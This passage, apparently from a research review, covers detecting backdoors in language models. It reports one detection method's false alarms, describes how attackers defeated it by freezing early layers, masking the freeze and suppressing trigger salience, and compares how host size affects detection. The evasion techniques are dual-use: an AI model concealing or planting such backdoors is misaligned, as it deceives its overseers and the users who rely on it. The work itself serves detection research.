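The Qwen threshold comes from a single clean model, so its smaller margin is also less certain. Changing the training settings could cause false alarms too. In one test, the method flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and they scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold. Khilar then rescaled each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models. This removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoored model in the test.

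Khilar froze only the token embeddings, so these backdoors could spread through all the layers. When an attacker also froze the first six layers, confining the backdoor to later ones, the method still found a trigger token in 12 of 14 models. With the first 13 layers frozen, the method found one in 4 of 8 models, and in none of 16 when the attacker hid the freeze by adding harmless changes. An attacker who trained the model to keep the trigger's salience low also defeated the method, without weakening the backdoor or reducing clean accuracy.

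The backdoor may not depend on the weights that reveal the trigger. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

### How much the host matters

Language models differ enormously in size, so they seem useful for testing whether a small backdoor is harder to detect in a large model. Published studies have come close to this test but have not run it. The table shows which weights could contain the backdoor in the main studies.

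| Study | Where the backdoor could be |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Rank-8 adapters on query and value matrices |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Adapters in 24 models, all weights in 23 |
| Khilar | All layers, or only the later ones in some tests |
| *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) | Adapters in one layer, nine layers or all layers |
| *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) | All weights, from the original training |

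The two Qwen3 models in CSO-LLM provide the best comparison of host sizes. With the stronger backdoors, the discrete version detected 79 of 80 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 75 of 80 in the 4-billion-parameter model. The embedding version, which follows gradients, detected 73 and 67. The much larger host therefore made little difference, but its adapters were also larger because it has more layers, so the comparison does not show how host size affects detection when the backdoor stays the same size.

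Khilar's method subtracts a model with the same base, which largely removes the host, but the rest of the fine-tuning can still obscure the trigger. The main tests used models with up to about 500 million parameters. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

Studies of how these backdoors work suggest that they are less compact than a one-neuron path. The language-switching study examined an 8-billion-parameter model that changes from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. The first 10% to 20% of the layers recognise the phrase, and the middle layers carry the signal in a direction separate from the one that normally represents the language, so a test for French would not detect it there. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that features which detect a trigger do not necessarily control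 the output, since forcing such a feature to a high value could leave the output unchanged. In a DFBA path, the same switch does both.

None of these studies tested trigger search on a path that is completely inactive without its trigger, or measured how much of the gradient came from the backdoor and how much from the host network.

The TopKLoRA models would allow a more direct test. The 75 models are based on models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and each responds to at least 94% of triggered prompts. Running the same trigger search on the one-layer and all-layer versions would show whether confining a backdoor to one layer makes it harder to find. To test whether a larger host model masks the backdoor, researchers would also need to increase the host's size while keeping the number of backdoor parameters fixed.
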